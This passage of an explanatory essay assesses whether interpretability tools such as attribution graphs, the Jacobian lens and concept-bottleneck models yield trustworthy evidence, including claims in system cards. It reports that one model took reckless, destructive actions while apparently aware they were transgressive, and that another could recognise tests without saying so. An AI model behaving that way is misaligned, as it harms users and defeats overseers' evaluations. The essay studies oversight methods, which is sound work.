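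Similar tools have helped with some implanted behaviours, and Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to the traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves. Natural behaviours show nothing unusual, because their cause is usually in the prompt. This also makes the conversation alone a strong baseline. The experiment does not show how the tools would perform when the cause is absent from the text, which is when developers most need them. It also excluded interventions, because altering the prompt or the activations would nearly amount to running the experiment whose result the predictor was supposed to predict. Attribution graphs followed by swaps therefore remain untested in this way.

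Defenders often say these tools are meant to suggest hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had helped explain odd behaviour, such as answering an English prompt in Russian. They gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour. In every case, the published cause was among the model's first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The tool may still have helped confirm those causes, but the researchers could probably have thought of them without it.

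The same data can also be used to train a model to predict its own behaviour. After training, Qwen3-8B and a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8 on claims from new investigations. But when the team trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same claims about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour as well as Qwen3-8B did, so these scores do not mean that the Qwen models had learned to inspect themselves.

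### Known answers inside the same model

An explanation method should get right the frontier-model behaviors that researchers already understand well before anyone trusts it on the rest. Attribution graphs fail one such check. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a language model continues with "Sally". Researchers had already found that in small transformers, an attention head does this by attending to the word that followed the earlier "Aunt" and copying it. The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer but leaves out the role of "Aunt", because the method freezes the attention patterns and so doesn't explain how the model selects the word to copy.

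In arithmetic, researchers can check a latent's label against every input in a range. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and charted when each latent was active. One latent that they had labeled as sums ending in 5, based on example texts alone, turned out to respond when a number ending in 6 was added to a number ending in 9. They also collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". No latent was active on all twelve, so a label such as "say 'during'" would be too broad for any of them. For most concepts, nobody can list every relevant input, so such labeling mistakes would go unnoticed.

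The Jacobian lens did better on a simple case. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while writing an unrelated sentence, and the lens showed 9 and then 7.

Success in explaining a known behaviour may not carry over to an unknown one. A common control is to plant a hint in a question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, then remove it to see whether the answer changes. Karvonen and colleagues cite work by Hase and Potts in which a training method gained 35 percentage points on planted hints but only 2 on a more general set of questions.

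### Claims about internals in system cards

The system card that a developer publishes with a new model describes the model's capabilities and safety test results. Some of Anthropic's 2026 cards include evidence from inside the model. Anthropic experimented with activation oracles and attribution graphs in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. For Claude Mythos Preview, according to the notes in *White-Box Interpretability*, it used a sparse autoencoder and picked out the important latents by gradient attribution. The labels on these latents include "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". A gradient attribution is evidence that a latent affects the output, but it does not test whether the label is accurate, and the arithmetic example suggests that labels need a separate test.

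In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. Read narrowly, this finding means that representations associated with wrongdoing are active while the model acts, which could happen simply because the text describes something destructive. A useful control would be to have the model take the same action with explicit permission and check whether the representations weaken. Karvonen and colleagues point out that questions like this have no known answer to compare with, and that most of the examples in such cards carry warnings about how far to trust the tools.

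Similar questions arise about whether a model recognises that it is being tested. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic's caveat that the model mentioned being tested less often than its predecessor, but further analysis suggested that it could often tell tests from real use without saying so. If so, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Gurnee and colleagues found concepts such as "fake" and "fictional" in the Jacobian lens during some safety tests. When they removed these concepts, the model sometimes behaved maliciously, which it had not done before. This is stronger evidence than a label on an active latent, because it links the representation to a change in behaviour. To rule out general disruption, an experimenter would also want to show that removing unrelated concepts of similar strength causes no such change.

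### Independent checks and missed behaviours

Anthropic does not release the weights of its Claude models, so outsiders can prompt the models but cannot repeat these measurements. They can try the methods on other models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the Jacobian lens findings on an open model for the commentary that Anthropic commissioned, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies the method of Ameisen and colleagues. Such work can show that a method is sound in general, but it cannot confirm what Anthropic found in Mythos 5.

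*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the models used to evaluate Opus 4.8 came largely from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Karvonen and colleagues also relied heavily on Claude models, but they obtained their labels by rerunning the target model on edited prompts, and they repeated the main test with predictors from two other companies. A developer writing a system card could take both precautions.

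It is harder to estimate how many behaviours an investigation misses, and success rates on implanted behaviours do not provide that estimate. The automated investigator in *Would This Change Your Answer?* considered only behaviours that appeared in at least 30% of responses. A behaviour that occurs once in a thousand responses would be absent from all 30 samples about 97% of the time. Tools that read activations have the same difficulty, since they cover only the runs that somebody chose to examine.

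### Proposals for better evidence

Karvonen and colleagues would judge a tool by whether it improves performance on a task with measurable answers, even if the task is only a proxy for the real one. This standard is useful because a tool can fail it, and there is less reason to rely on a tool for unknown answers if it adds nothing when the answers can be checked. But a proxy is informative only to the extent that it resembles the real use, and anyone with access to the model could answer the questions in this test by running the edited prompt. Lindsey and colleagues prefer to judge a method by the discoveries it makes possible, as one would a microscope. That suits exploratory science, but it requires an independent way to distinguish discoveries from plausible mistakes.

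Moshkovitz and colleagues want definitions and evaluation to come before new methods. They recommend stating what an explanation is for, proving or measuring the properties it needs, and then checking with real users that those properties help. Only 11% of the papers they surveyed included a study with users. An automated score would be justified if it predicted how well people perform a particular task with the explanation. They anticipate the objection that this is slow and that developers need usable tools now, and answer that a succession of unproven methods would be slower in the end. The objection has some force for frontier models, which may be obsolete before anyone has agreed on a definition. They also exempt from their criticism research whose main aim is scientific understanding of model internals. The exemption would cover an attribution graph in a research paper, but it is harder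 to extend to the same graph in a system card, where the graph supports a judgement about safety.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues for training the explanation into the model, because post-hoc tools explain models that were never trained to make those explanations valid. For example, a classifier may be able to read a concept from the activations even if the model does not use it. The paper's last author, Julius Adebayo, was also the first author of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

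Their model, Steerling-8B, has a layer of labelled concepts just before its output. In simplified form, it writes the last hidden state as *h* = *k* + *u*, where *k* combines labelled concepts and *u* holds everything else. The output step is linear, so the score for token *y* is

*h*·*W*_y = *k*·*W*_y + *u*·*W*_y,

and *k*·*W*_y splits further into one exact contribution per concept. The labels come from an automated system that sorted text into more than 33,000 concepts. The training also deals with the problem of leaving a feature out. Steerling-8B learns by filling in masked words, so a missing word is something it has seen constantly in training.

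Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Madsen and colleagues also report that the concept layer reduced performance by a small, fixed amount across a thousandfold range of computation.

The exact sum covers only the last step. It shows how much "debt" contributed to a word, but not how the earlier layers, which are still an ordinary transformer, computed that "debt" was present. The remainder *u* can carry anything the labels leave out, including behaviours nobody thought to name. The evidence on trade-offs also stops at 8 billion parameters, so a developer would have to train a new frontier model to find out whether it holds at that scale, and existing models would still need to be explained by other means.
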